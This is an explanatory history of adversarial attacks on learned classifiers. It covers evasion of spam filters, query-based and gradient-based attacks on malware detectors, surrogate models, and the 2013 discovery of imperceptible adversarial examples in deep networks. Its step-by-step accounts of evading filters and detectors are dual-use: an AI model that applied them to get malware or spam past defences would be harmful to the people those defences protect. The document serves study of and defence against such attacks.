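# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning models: their discovery, their causes and their recognition as a safety concern

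## What an adversarial attack on a learned model is

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is an attempt to make the model err by giving it an input chosen for that purpose. The target may be a spam filter, a malware detector, a face-recognition gate or the part of a self-driving car that reads road signs. The attacker can submit an email, a file or an image as any user could, without breaking into the computer or altering the program. If the attack succeeds, the model may classify a malicious file as harmless or a stop sign as a yield sign.

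A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers fitted to data, not on rules that a person wrote. Since 2012 the leading models in image recognition have been deep networks, which are learned models built of many successive layers. Adversarial attacks began to attract wide interest shortly afterwards, when researchers found that they could change the label a deep network gave to a photograph by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Many accounts therefore describe the attacks as a danger that nobody knew of before deep learning. Security researchers dispute this, since some of them had been deceiving learned spam filters since about 2004. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, lists the belief that the field began in 2014 as the main misconception about it. Whether they are right depends on the written record, and on what counts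 as an attack and as knowing about it.

### Training, testing and the same-distribution assumption

Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. To build one for road signs, a developer collects photographs and labels each with the correct class. The computer stores each photograph as a list of numbers, x, giving the brightness of each colour at each pixel. The label is a class, y. The developer then picks a function f whose output depends on x and on a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights. A loss function scores each output. The loss is near zero when the model gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the collected examples small.

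The training program uses calculus to compute a slope for each weight, which tells how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up a little. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the slopes again on another batch of examples, and repeats this many times. The list of slopes is called a gradient, and the procedure is called gradient descent.

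An attacker can run nearly the same calculation while keeping the weights fixed and varying the input. The slopes then show how the model's output changes with each part of the input. In the literature on attacks, "gradient" usually means these slopes. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) illustrates the method with a picture of an airplane. The attacker works out which way to shift the pixels to raise the probability of "cat", shifts them slightly that way, and gets an image that the model labels a cat.

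Before releasing a classifier, the developer measures its accuracy on labelled examples held back from training. That accuracy predicts performance in use only if training and test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution, an assumption statisticians abbreviate to "i.i.d." The test images are new but of the same kind as the training images, and no draw affects another. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) point out that this assumption helped people design good algorithms but implicitly ruled out anyone tampering with the inputs.

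The assumption often fails without an attacker, and a change of camera can be enough to break it. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture to security researchers, Goodfellow (2018) describes photographing an apple in a mesh bag with his phone. An advanced vision model tagged the picture only as "material". His family weren't sure it showed an apple, but they could tell it was fruit.

An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption that inputs are independent and come from the training distribution. Goodfellow distinguishes two ways of doing this. The attacker can choose inputs unlike those in the training distribution, such as a stop sign with stickers placed to mislead the model, or can find a single input that works and send it repeatedly, so that the inputs are no longer independent. Repetition can make a test score very misleading. Suppose that a spam filter errs on one message in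 a thousand, which is good enough for mail from ordinary senders. A spammer who finds one message that gets through can send it a million times, and the filter's error rate on that spammer's mail is then 100 per cent, even though the test correctly measured the error rate on ordinary mail. Partly for this reason, if two models err equally often, Goodfellow would prefer one with some randomness, which does not make the same mistake every time on the same input.

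### A broad definition and a narrow test

Goodfellow reports that he coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write the 2013 paper, led by Christian Szegedy, that described the effect in deep networks. In that paper, the term meant an image with a tiny alteration. Its usage has since changed, and Goodfellow concedes that there is no generally accepted definition. He prefers the one in a 2017 post he wrote with colleagues at OpenAI, which defines an adversarial example as an input "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake".

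He stresses three things about this wording. First, it doesn't require a small alteration, or any alteration. The apple in the bag counts because he deliberately looked for a scene that would confuse the model. Second, errors are judged against correct behaviour rather than human perception. People are often the best available judges of what a photograph shows, but optical illusions fool them too, and a model could in principle be harder to fool than a person. Third, an input counts even if it fails to fool the model. If only successful inputs counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100 per cent by definition and could not be used to compare models.

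The official definition from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, is narrower. It describes adversarial examples as altered inputs that resemble the original and change the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. Goodfellow's definition requires neither the resemblance nor the success. The choice of definition affects which attacks belong in the history. A spam message with twenty harmless words added is an adversarial example under the 2017 definition but a doubtful case under one that requires close resemblance.

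Most experiments use a test that is narrower still. Take an input x that the model classifies correctly as y. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a list of changes to the input, such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with the size of δ at most ε.

The norm bound, ε, is the size of the largest perturbation that the test allows, under a stated measure of distance. The most common measure for images is the greatest change to any single value. Computers usually store each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a bound of ε = 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 8, about 3 per cent of the full range. A value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. The attacker may change every value in the image at once, and a colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. Other measures count how many pixels change, or add up the changes over the whole image.

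Goodfellow argues for bounding the change so that researchers can test a model on altered images without relabelling them, not to keep the change invisible. Scoring the model requires each image's true label, and paying people to label every altered image is slow and expensive. If the alteration is small enough, the original label still holds. On this view, ε should be as large as possible without changing what the picture shows. The measure of distance matters for the same reason. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow found a 4 and a 9 that were 2.83 apart in straight-line distance, while a digit and a copy of it with random noise added were 4.8 apart. Measured by the largest change to any pixel, the noisy copy was 0.3 away, while digits of different classes were at least 0.76 apart.

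Such a test measures robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack within the norm bound. The true value may be lower than the measured one, because a better attack may make the model misclassify more inputs.

Goodfellow calls the test a "toy game", useful because it is clear and hard, and he doubts that real attackers will stay inside the bound. Biggio and Roli object to the related practice of searching for the smallest change that flips the label, which measures how sensitive a model is. Someone trying to get past a malware detector has no reason to keep the change that small, and will push the model as far into error as the permitted changes allow. Biggio and Roli want researchers to plot accuracy as the bound increases, because a model that looks better at one value of ε may lose accuracy faster as ε grows.

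### Threat models

No result about an attack means much without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

Researchers call an attack targeted if the attacker wants the model to make a particular error, and untargeted if any error will do. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder trying to enter a secure building with a face-recognition lock. She gains nothing if the system mistakes her for another stranger, so she needs a targeted attack that makes it identify her as someone allowed in.

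Attackers' knowledge of the model ranges from complete to very limited. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute its gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has limited knowledge of the model, or can only send it queries and read the answers. Goodfellow complains that authors use "black-box" for different amounts of access, and Biggio and Roli add that no attacker knows nothing. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and roughly what sort of pictures the developer trained it on. That is often enough to train a substitute model and compute adversarial examples against it. Many of these examples also work on the target model, a tendency known as transfer.

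What an attacker can change depends on the application. A malware author can add instructions that never run, but the file must still do its harm. A person who puts tape on a stop sign can alter the sign, but cannot directly edit the pixels that a car's computer receives from its camera.

Goodfellow would also specify which side commits first. If the attacker does, the defender can train on the attack and usually wins. But an attacker who moves second can study the defence and design an attack to defeat it, which is called an adaptive attack. He gives this as the main reason the problem remains unsolved.

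A threat model also distinguishes adversarial examples from related attacks. In an evasion attack, as the security literature has long called it, the attacker uses adversarial examples against a finished model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data used to train the model. In model theft, the attacker sends a model many inputs and uses the outputs to train a copy.

### Comparison with a software fault

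Computers accepted malicious inputs long before anyone trained a deep network. In a buffer overflow, for example, a programmer sets aside a fixed stretch of memory, say 64 characters for a user's name, and forgets to check the length of the input. An attacker sends more than 64 characters, the surplus overwrites the neighbouring memory, and a carefully designed input can make the computer run commands hidden in it. An adversarial attack on a learned model also sends a crafted input to a program in normal use. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) adopts the definition of a vulnerability used in security practice, which is a condition or behaviour that lets someone violate a written or unwritten security policy, and both attacks exploit a vulnerability in this sense. The argument that adversarial attacks are different rests on four claims, each of which can be tested against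 evidence.

The most common claim about these attacks is that they exploit a fault in how models learn. An engineer can point to the line of code that causes an overflow, but *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) argues that a learned model rarely contains such a simple, localised mistake, because data shaped it and not a programmer. The Belfer Center at Harvard likewise traces the attacks to inherent limits of the algorithms. In March 2020 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, wrote the problem up on the form it uses for ordinary bugs, but it left the severity scores undefined and notified no vendor, since the flaw belonged to no particular product. CERT/CC called it "a vulnerability in the algorithm" and blamed the use of gradient descent to train neural networks.

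That diagnosis is probably too specific. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot report successful adversarial examples against decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which do not depend on gradient descent. CERT/CC's formal statement is also loose. In it, the label changes under a perturbation smaller than "some arbitrary" ε, which cannot be right if that means "however small". An ordinary network's output varies continuously with its input, so the label stays the same within some distance of any input that is not exactly on the border between two labels. One has to measure how short that distance is. Learned models also run on conventional software, which has conventional bugs. *Summoning Demons*, a study of such bugs, notes that a memory-corruption flaw could let an attacker corrupt the whole table of data a model works on, whereas an adversarial input affects only the attacker's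 own entries.

Finding a weakness in a learned model also differs from finding one in ordinary software. To find a buffer overflow, people read code or feed a program odd inputs until it crashes, and turning the crash into a working attack takes skill and knowledge of that program. An attacker finds an adversarial example by solving an optimisation problem, and the same method can be used on any model with a usable gradient. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot report that three standard methods almost always succeeded against undefended models on typical benchmark tasks. CERT/CC estimates that an attack takes from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing. Lohn and Hoffman think such results make attackers look more capable than they are. A pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from an image classifier has to work from every angle and in every light, because a single clear frame is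 enough to reveal the launcher.

An overflow affects every copy of the same program, but normally not a rival program written by other people. Adversarial examples can also fool models that different people trained separately, though their success rate varies widely. In an experiment on handwritten digits that Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot reproduce, the share of examples that fooled the target ranged from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent, depending on the types of model the attacker used and targeted. An attacker can improve the odds by fooling several models at once. In a test on five image networks that Goodfellow cites, images built to fool four of them left the fifth with an accuracy of between 0 and 6 per cent. However, Lohn and Hoffman observe that many products adapt to their owners. An input that unlocks one person's phone may do nothing to another phone of the same make.

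The contrast looks sharpest in repair. A length check fixes an overflow, and the vendor sends it to every user as a patch. The best-known defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the developer makes adversarial examples against the model as it learns and trains it on them. This helps but doesn't solve the problem. Lohn and Hoffman describe the winning entry in one competition to harden an image classifier, where accuracy fell from 79 to 62 per cent, training used over a billion images, and the attacks still succeeded more than half the time. They also report early signs that defending against one attack can make a model more vulnerable to another, so that a model which no longer overlooks a disguised tank may become easier to trick into seeing tanks that are not there. But they note that conventional computing has also had flaws that could not be fully fixed.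 The fixes for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of processors, were also slow to arrive and made computers run slower. The difference in repair may therefore be one of degree.

### Three senses of "unknown"

The claim that adversarial attacks were unknown before deep learning can mean three things. One is that nobody knew of them, which a single earlier paper would refute. Candidates include work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and the spam-filter studies of 2004, which NIST cites as early instances.

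It can also mean that security researchers knew about these attacks when the people building deep networks did not. An early publication date can't show whether that is so, because the question is whether the people building deep networks had read the earlier work. Biggio and Roli maintain that deep-network researchers independently rediscovered much that was already in print. Goodfellow suggests that they had not gone looking because, until about 2013, it was hard to get machine learning to work even on ordinary test data. When "mistakes were the rule, not the exception", hardly anyone was interested in one more way of producing a mistake.

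Or it can mean that people knew of the attacks but thought they were a problem only for systems like spam filters, which people have a motive to evade. Someone in 2006 could have known that a few added words could get a message past a spam filter and still have had no reason to expect anything similar from a system that recognises photographs. This version is the hardest to check. It depends on what early researchers expected of models other than the ones they had attacked, and on whether anyone outside computer security was paying attention to their work.

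## Attacks on spam filters and malware detectors, 2002 to 2013

The oldest attack in Biggio and Roli's history of the field dates from 2002, when Matsumoto and colleagues made fake fingerprints out of plastic-like materials and used them to mislead systems that identify people by their prints. Its connection to later attacks on machine-learning models is doubtful. A good copy has the ridges of the real finger, so the system matches the pattern correctly and errs only in accepting a copy. The attacker needs a print to copy but doesn't need to know how the system weighs its inputs. Attacks on spam filters are closer to the later work because they exploited what the filters had learned.

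### Innocent words in spam

Many learned spam filters of the time used a method called naive Bayes. The user sorts some mail into spam and legitimate messages, and the filter counts how often each word occurs in each pile. For a new message, the filter divides each word's frequency in spam by its frequency in legitimate mail and multiplies the ratios together. Multiplying the result by the overall ratio of spam to legitimate mail gives the odds that the message is spam. The method is "naive" because it treats words as if they occurred independently.

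Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each word then has a fixed weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks a message if the sum of its words' weights exceeds a threshold. Models that add up fixed weights are called linear. A spammer can lower the sum by adding words with negative weights, or by removing or disguising words with positive ones. Graham wrote in *So Far, So Good* that these were the only two ways past such a filter.

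Paul Graham, whose August 2002 essay did much to promote these filters, didn't expect added words to work. He argued that December that the words that best mark a message as innocent are the names of the recipient's friends and family and the terms of the recipient's work (quoted in Graham-Cumming, 2006, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*). These words differ from person to person, and Graham thought spammers had no way to find them out.

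John Graham-Cumming, who wrote a naive Bayes filter called POPFile, remarked in *The Spammer's Compendium* (2003) that spammers seemed to have noticed filters like his and begun to respond. At the MIT Spam Conference in early 2004, he presented two attacks that he had tested on his own mail. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04 per cent of the altered messages got through. The second gave the attacker feedback through a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when someone opens the message. He used this feedback to train a second filter on the added words. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get spam past the filter. He considered this attack impractical, and a user could stop it by turning off remote images.

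A member of a programmers' mailing list suggested that an attacker could find useful words more easily by collecting them from a victim's web pages and public posts. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, replied that he had tried this. His filter treated about 40 per cent of the uncommon words he found near his own email address as pure signs of legitimate mail. The useful words were personal, as Graham had said, but many of them were on the web.

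Results varied with the filter. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu took one short spam that two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, both caught. They added words to it, making 1,000 variants for each number of words added. With 100 common English words added, SpamBayes labelled 943 variants legitimate and was unsure of the other 57. With 100 words picked at random from a dictionary, it labelled none legitimate but was unsure of 978. CRM114 caught every variant in both tests. When Wittel and Wu trained SpamBayes on the original spam and repeated the test with 100 common words, 735 variants still got through. Graham-Cumming reports the criticism that the messages had very little header information, which most filters rely on heavily.

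POPFile had a weakness of its own, because it counted every repetition of a word. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) took an advertisement for cheap drugs that POPFile had blocked, at odds of about 5,800 to 1 that it was spam, and added the word "one" a thousand times. POPFile treated the word as nearly neutral, with a probability of 0.464 for spam and 0.536 for legitimate mail. Each repetition therefore divided the odds of spam by only about 1.153, but a thousand repetitions divided them by about 10⁶². POPFile passed the message with a spam probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁹. From the records of long-time users, they estimated that repeating a single common word often enough would work 50 to 80 per cent of the time. A simple fix would be to cap the number of times POPFile counted a word.

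### Classification as a game

In May 2004 Fawcett, in *"In Vivo" Spam Filtering*, observed that data-mining researchers had generally treated spam detection as a static problem of sorting text. Three months later, at a data-mining conference, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues went beyond these experiments on particular filters and proposed, in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), a general theory in which the sender reacts to the filter. They modelled classification as a game between two players with costs and payoffs. The attacker gains when a malicious message gets through, but each change to the message has a cost. The filter gains from correct labels and loses from wrong ones, and it loses more by blocking a legitimate message than by missing a spam.

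The attacker's best move is to make the cheapest set of changes that brings the message under the threshold, if they cost less than the attacker stands to gain. A made-up filter with five words illustrates how to find these changes. The filter blocks any message that scores more than 1.0.

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| pills | +3.0 |
| offer | +1.5 |
| thanks | −0.5 |
| meeting | −2.0 |
| agenda | −2.5 |

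A spam message contains "pills" and "offer" and scores 4.5, and the spammer has to bring the score down to 1.0 or less to get it past the filter. No single change is enough. Adding "agenda" leaves 2.0, and writing "pills" as "p1lls", which the filter doesn't recognise, leaves 1.5. Adding both "agenda" and "meeting" brings the score to 0.0, so the minimum is two changes. If all changes count equally, the spammer can always find the minimum by making the change that lowers the score most, then the next most effective one, and so on until the score is low enough. This works because no other set of the same number of changes would lower the score further.

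Dalvi and colleagues used this rule when the spammer could only add words, each at a cost of one unit. If changes have different costs, the problem becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which here means picking items that reach a required total value with the least total weight. It is hard to solve exactly when there are many items, but they gave a method that gets as close to the exact answer as desired.

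They tested the attack on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Getting a spam message through was worth 20 units to the attacker, which allowed up to 20 added words. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages the filter missed when blocking a legitimate message was counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

| Changes allowed | Standard filter | Filter that expects the attack |
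|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not tested |
| Up to 20 added words | 481 | 93 |
| Up to 200 added characters | 477 | 94 |
| Up to 20 words replaced by synonyms | 408 | 164 |

With 20 added words, every spam message got past the standard filter. The second filter did far better because it was designed around the attacker's method. When a message looked legitimate, the filter identified which spam messages the attacker would have turned into that one, and added their probabilities to the evidence that it was spam.

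The results in the table are better than this defence would have achieved in use, because the filter was given the attacker's exact costs and rule, while the attacker still assumed a filter that made no allowance for attacks. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides respond to each other over many rounds, with the attacker still treating each new filter as an ordinary naive Bayes filter. The two sides never settled into fixed strategies. The filter came to treat words that the attacker used heavily in one round as signs of spam, so the attacker dropped them, and the filter then came to treat them as innocent again.

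### Learning a filter's weak points by querying it

The attacker in this game knows every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could learn by sending messages and seeing which ones the filter blocked. A spammer could do this by opening an account protected by the same filter.

They measure a filter's weakness by the number of queries an attacker needs to find a message that gets through and differs as little as possible, or nearly as little as possible, from the one the spammer would ideally send. They call a type of filter learnable if this number grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The attacker only has to find one such message, not reconstruct the whole filter.

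If a linear filter's inputs are continuous, an attacker can estimate all its weights to any accuracy with a manageable number of queries. If each input records only whether a word is present, even deciding whether a given word ever affects the result can be intractable. Lowd and Meek proved that attackers can still get a message through with at most twice the minimum number of changes to the spam they want to send. The attacker starts with a legitimate message that the filter passes and treats each difference from the desired spam as a change. The attacker undoes unnecessary changes one by one, then looks for pairs of changes that a single different change could replace, and repeats both steps until neither helps. If another message got through with fewer than half as many changes, at least one of its changes would do more than the two weakest changes in the current message combined, and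 the attacker would already have made that swap.

To test the method, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled. They set both filters strictly enough to block 10 per cent of legitimate mail. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, attacks took a median of 23 word changes and 261,000 queries against naive Bayes, and 10 changes and 119,000 queries against maximum entropy. When the attacker tried only the 1,000 most common words, the median number of queries fell to 25,000 and 10,000, while the changes rose to 34 and 12. These figures leave out attacks that failed at the first step because the attacker couldn't find a single word that affected the label, which happened in 16 per cent of runs against naive Bayes and 28 per cent against maximum entropy. Even the worst successful attack used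 only 50 per cent more changes than necessary.

Tens of thousands of test messages is a lot for one spammer, but Lowd and Meek had designed the method to be easy to analyse and expected that knowledge of email would sharply reduce the number. They pursued this in a second 2005 paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, which describes padding a message with words typical of legitimate mail as one of the most common techniques spammers already used. In Graham-Cumming's summary of their results, random words and merely common words failed against the naive Bayes filter, while words more common in legitimate mail than in spam succeeded. Attacks with feedback worked very well. Retraining the filter stopped all the attacks, even when some of the retraining data was tainted.

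### A taxonomy of attacks, and image spam

By 2006 there were enough attacks to classify. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues sorted them by whether they happen during training or afterwards, and sketched possible defences. Biggio and Roli describe a later, extended version of the scheme, which calls poisoning attacks causative because they affect training, and evasion attacks exploratory because they come afterwards. An integrity attack gets something harmful past a system that otherwise works normally, while an availability attack makes the system useless to its legitimate users. The scheme also separates attacks aimed at particular messages or users from those aimed at any.

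In this scheme, one spam message can serve two kinds of attack. In Guillion and Graham-Cumming's experiment, the thousand repetitions of a common word got the message past POPFile, which is evasion. When a user then corrected the filter, it learned to treat the word as a strong sign of spam. After three such corrections, with the words "thanks", "next" and "end", POPFile blocked an ordinary email that contained them. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, published by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues in 2008, showed that an attacker who controlled only 1 per cent of the training messages could make SpamBayes useless. An attacker could also keep particular emails from reaching a victim.

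From 2005, according to Biggio and Roli, spammers put their messages in attached images to evade filters that analysed text. They sent a great deal of this image spam in 2006 and 2007. Defenders compared attachments with known spam images and used character-recognition software to extract the words. Spammers responded by adding random noise to the images, much like the distortions in the puzzles websites use to block automated programs. Defenders then trained models on the images' visual properties, and the volume of image spam has since fallen.

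By about 2007, spammers were altering images for profit to defeat the software that read them. Their method was cruder than the later attacks on deep networks. The noise they added was plainly visible, and they didn't need to calculate it from a model. They only had to keep the words readable to customers.

### The belief that nonlinear models would resist

A linear model is easy to attack because each feature has a fixed weight, so the spammer in the five-word example can rank the words once and work down the list. In a nonlinear model, the effect of a feature depends on the others, so a word that helps one message past the filter may not help another. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013; posted online in 2017), note that earlier work on evasion had covered only linear models and models in which one of the two classes forms a region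 without hollows.

*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2018) also mentions an earlier report that nonlinear malware detectors could withstand evasion. A reader could reasonably have concluded that linear models were the problem and that a better model would largely solve it.

Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto credit the 2013 paper on evasion, which they had all worked on, with showing for the first time that nonlinear malware detectors can be vulnerable. Using a nonlinear model was therefore not enough to protect a detector.

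### Descending the gradient

The attack begins with a malicious file x⁰, described as a list of numbers, and a detector that gives every file x a score g(x). The detector labels the file legitimate if the score is below zero and malicious otherwise. The attacker looks for the file x that solves this problem:

make g(x) as low as possible, subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

Here d measures the distance between the altered file and the original, and d_max is the most the attacker may change. Biggio and colleagues choose d to reflect the attacker's effort. For a PDF, d is the number of keywords added. They seek the lowest possible score, not just one below zero, because a defender could lower the threshold slightly and stop a file that scores just below zero.

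The attacker computes the gradient of g at the current file and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If the step goes beyond d_max, the attacker moves the file back to the edge of the permitted region. The attacker repeats these steps until the gain becomes negligible. For a linear detector the gradient is the same everywhere, so, as in the spam example, the attacker adds the most helpful keyword up to its limit and then turns to the next. For a nonlinear detector the gradient changes as the file changes, so the attacker recomputes it at each step. Polina Golland had published a technique for kernel classifiers in 2002 that also followed the gradient through the input space, and Biggio and colleagues say it inspired theirs.

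Descent can fail in two ways. The path may reach a flat stretch where the gradient is close to zero and gives no direction. Or it may lead to files unlike anything in the training data, where the score means little and an attacker working from an estimate of the detector can't rely on it. To deal with both, Biggio and colleagues added a second term:

F(x) = g(x) − λ p(x).

p(x) estimates how common files like x are among legitimate ones, and λ sets how much that counts. Minimising F moves the file towards where legitimate files are concentrated, which they call mimicry. This usually takes more changes but makes the altered file more likely to get through.

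An attacker who can't see inside the detector trains a substitute, which the paper calls a surrogate. The attacker collects files from a similar source, submits them to the real detector to get its labels, and trains a model of the same type on the labeled files. The attacker then runs the descent on the surrogate and sends the resulting file to the real detector.

Biggio and colleagues first illustrated the method on handwritten digits from MNIST. They trained a linear classifier on 100 examples to tell a 3 from a 7, then attacked an image of a 3. They limited the total change in brightness to 5,000 grey levels, about 2.5 per cent of the maximum for an image of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 255. Without mimicry, the altered image only weakly resembled a 7, but the classifier reliably labelled it as one. With mimicry, the image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

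The main experiment used 500 malicious PDF files and 500 harmless ones. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file's internal structure. Deleting an object from a PDF is likely to corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the attack could add up to 50 keywords but not remove any. Biggio and colleagues set each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of harmless files and measured how many malicious files it missed.

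Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a malicious file was almost always enough to get it past a linear detector. A nonlinear support vector machine, which scores a file by its similarity to stored examples, was harder to evade. Small neural networks with a single hidden layer at first seemed much more robust than either, but this was largely because of a weakness in the attack. For most malicious files, the network's score hardly changed with small changes to the file, so the descent stopped after a few steps. When mimicry was added to give the descent a direction, the attack succeeded far more often against the neural networks and against some of the support vector machines.

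Biggio and colleagues trained the surrogate on only 100 files, a fifth of the number used for the real detector. Without mimicry, attacks based on the surrogate succeeded only slightly less often than attacks based on the detector itself. However, they assumed that the attacker knew which keywords the detector counted and what type of model it was. They also tested the attack on lists of keyword counts rather than real PDF files, though they thought that turning the lists back into PDFs would be straightforward.

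### What researchers knew by 2013

Adversarial attacks were known before deep learning. Biggio and Roli date the first work in the field to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, which is somewhat late. Graham-Cumming had presented his attack with feedback some months before, and Graham had discussed padding spam with innocent words in 2002. Dalvi and colleagues begin their paper by saying that spammers had already learned to fool naive Bayes filters in this way. Kearns and Li's 1988 work is older still, but it deals with malicious errors in training data and so belongs to the history of poisoning.

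Biggio and Roli have a stake in this question, because they wrote the history and had both worked on the 2013 attack. An author's biography printed with *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) describes Biggio as the first to demonstrate gradient-based attacks on machine-learning models. Anyone can check the dates they give against the original papers. Their claim that researchers on deep networks later rediscovered "well-known phenomena" needs more care, because it depends on how much of the later work one regards as the same phenomenon.

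By the end of 2013 researchers had published attacks that minimise the cost of changes, attacks that rely only on queries, and attacks that follow the gradient of a nonlinear model or a surrogate of it. They had published for machine-learning researchers as well as security specialists. Biggio and Roli point to a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and to a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* that followed. Another workshop took place at Dagstuhl in Germany in 2013. At ICML, another leading conference, Globerson and Roweis presented a method in 2006 for training classifiers to withstand the loss of input features, and tested it on pairs of handwritten digits. The designers of deep networks could have come across this work at their own conferences, though that doesn't show that many did.

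The neural networks in the 2013 PDF experiment had one hidden layer and about 100 inputs, and they chose between two classes. They were much simpler than the deep networks that were then learning to recognise photographs. The surrogate was always the same type of model as its target, so the experiment couldn't show that an attack on one type would fool another. The limit on changes represented lost sales for Lowd and Meek, and the attacker's effort for Biggio and colleagues. None of these experiments based the limit on what a person would notice.

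The third reading of the claim, that people knew of the attacks but thought of them as a problem for systems with enemies, fits the record best. Dalvi and colleagues thought such attacks might occur well beyond text, including in fraud detection, web search and aerial surveillance of camouflaged targets, but every example they list involves an opponent with something to gain. Biggio and colleagues likewise begin from the "intrinsic adversarial nature" of security applications and present the digits as a toy example. None of these papers predicts that an accurate model for recognising ordinary photographs would fail on images that look unchanged to a person, which Szegedy and colleagues reported at the end of 2013.

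## The experiments that found the effect in deep networks

### A study of what networks had learned

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) made adversarial examples famous, though only part of the paper is about them. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to see what a trained network had learned, and they began with its units, the small calculations that make up each layer. Researchers usually interpreted a unit by collecting the images that activated it most strongly and looking for a shared feature, such as a round stroke at the bottom of a digit. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random mixtures of units and found that those images had just as much in common. They concluded that individual units were no more meaningful than random mixtures of them.

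They then tested how a network's output changes when an image it classifies correctly is altered very slightly. They expected little effect, because a tiny change to a photograph of a bus doesn't alter what the photograph shows, and a network that does well on new photographs should tolerate it. Earlier arguments about how deep networks generalise had concerned harder cases, such as the same object seen from another side, and had assumed that networks could handle tiny changes.

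To test it, they took an image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l, and looked for the change r that solves this problem:

make ‖r‖ as small as possible, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here ‖r‖ is the straight-line length of the change. The problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a substitute for it:

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l).

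The loss falls as the network gives the wrong label l more probability, so minimising the second term makes the network more likely to label the image l, while minimising the first keeps the image close to x. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimisation routine, and searched over c for a small change that still produced the label l. They fixed the label and made the change as small as they could, whereas Biggio and colleagues had limited the size of the change and minimised the detector's score.

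They tried this on AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and on small networks trained on MNIST digits. They also tried it on a network with about a billion weights that had learned from 10 million YouTube images, to which they added a classifier for cars. They found a close adversarial example for every image they tried. The paper shows randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly before the change and "ostrich" after it. The average change over 64 such images was 0.0065, less than two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

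Random noise reduced accuracy far less than adversarial changes did. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of some digits that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51 per cent right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

The paper introduces the term "adversarial examples" on its second page but uses "adversarial negatives" in its closing discussion, perhaps after hard-negative mining, the practice in computer vision of retraining a model on examples it gets wrong. The word "adversarial" had appeared in the titles of papers on spam since 2004, but none of the 13 works that Szegedy and colleagues cite is about spam, malware or security, and they discuss no attacker. They treat the effect as a puzzle about generalisation, asking how a network can do so well on new images yet fail on images that look the same. They may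 have known of the earlier attacks without citing them, but the reference list is some evidence that they did not.

### Moving examples to other networks

To check whether the effect was an accident of how one network trained, Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for one model and fed them to others.

They first trained six models on the same digits. Two were networks with two hidden layers, one with 100 units in each layer and one with 200. Examples made for the larger network caused the smaller one to err on 20.3 per cent of images, but examples made for the smaller network caused the larger one to err on only 6.6 per cent. Both networks labelled every unaltered training image correctly, and still did so when random noise larger than the adversarial changes was added. The results for linear classifiers are harder to interpret, because one of them already misclassified 21.2 per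 cent of unaltered images, and examples made for the other types of model raised that to 24.8 per cent at most.

For a second test, the researchers split the 60,000 training images into halves. They trained networks A and B, whose hidden layers differed in size, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layers as A, on the second. They then made adversarial examples from the test images, first using the smallest change that caused a misclassification and then enlarging that change from about 0.06 to 0.1.

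| Made for | Tested on | Error with smallest change | Error with enlarged change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B (same images, different layers) | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A (same images, different layers) | 6.3% | 96% |
| A | C (different images, same layers) | 5.9% | 43% |
| C | A (different images, same layers) | 8.2% | 27% |
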